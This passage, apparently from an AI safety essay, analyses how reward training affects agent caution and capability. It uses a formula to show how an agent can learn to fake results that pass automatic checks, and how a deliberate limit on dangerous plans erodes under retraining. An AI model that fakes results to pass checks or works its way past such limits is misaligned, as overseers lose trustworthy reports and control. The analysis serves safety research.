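All of these methods let the agent act while it is still confused. This does little harm in a card game or a good simulator, but it is more dangerous on a road, where the most informative trials are those in which the car fails to brake.

Repairing the confusion removes both a source of accidents and a limit on ability, but not necessarily at the same rate. The padlock player lost most of its false certainty and gained almost no ability. The card player had no false certainty to begin with, and retraining made it willing to start a plan that it could already finish. People who hold the reassuring view hoped it would lack that ability.

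Whether an agent first becomes more careful or more capable depends partly on which records the engineers keep for training. An agent learns to doubt its guesses when the records include failures. If it trains only on its successes, it learns to attempt longer plans but, in a case like the two boxes, stays just as certain, so it could become more capable without becoming more careful. This follows from the two toy problems and nobody has shown it in a large model, but it is still a reason for developers to keep the failures.

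Training on a reward can also introduce faults that imitation did not have. Douglas and colleagues' proof gives a simple formula for a single decision. After k rounds,

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ.

Here a "win" is whatever the training process counts as one. As an invented example, suppose honest work passes an automatic check 80 percent of the time and faked results pass 90 percent. If the agent starts by faking one result in a thousand, each round multiplies the odds of faking by 0.9/0.8, and after 59 rounds it fakes more often than not. The theorem guarantees that the agent gets better at passing the check, even if it does so by faking results.

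A real example may be agents' failure to ask for missing facts, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to training that rewards finished tasks. They improved the behavior by rewarding useful questions, so training with rewards can make an agent ask more or less, depending on what is rewarded.

Practice can also supply new misleading cues. Anthropic considers this one possible explanation for why its models readily assumed they were in a simulation. The ant that practiced in only one kind of wind made a similar mistake.

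### Whether a deliberate limit would last

Douglas and colleagues, who raised the idea of keeping an agent confused on purpose, do not test how long such a limit would survive.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly retraining can make a rare action common. Suppose developers make the first step of a dangerous plan so unattractive that the agent takes it once in a million runs. Suppose also that this step always leads to success, while the alternatives succeed half the time. Retraining on successes then doubles the odds of the agent taking the step each round, so after 20 rounds it takes the step about half the time. Making the step a thousand times rarer at the start would delay this by only ten rounds.

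The limit lasts much longer if the agent gains little by breaking it in later training. If the alternatives already succeed 99 percent of the time, the same change takes almost 1,400 rounds. If the agent never takes the step, there is no success to reinforce. Training also can't correct a false belief about what the agent can control unless a training run shows the agent what happens when it tries.

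Developers could use this by keeping the dangerous actions out of all later training. But large models can apply what they learn on one task to another, as the model that Trinh and colleagues trained to ask questions did. Training on long, harmless plans could make a model more likely to start other long plans, including those its developers meant to spoil. Some randomness in its choices would then be enough for one of those plans to succeed for the first time.

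A deliberate limit is therefore unlikely to survive the ordinary training that makes an agent useful, unless that training gives the agent no reason to cross it. Developers who relied on such a limit would have to test for it after every round of training and restore it if it was lost. They would also need to control who trains the model afterwards, which they cannot do once they have published its weights.
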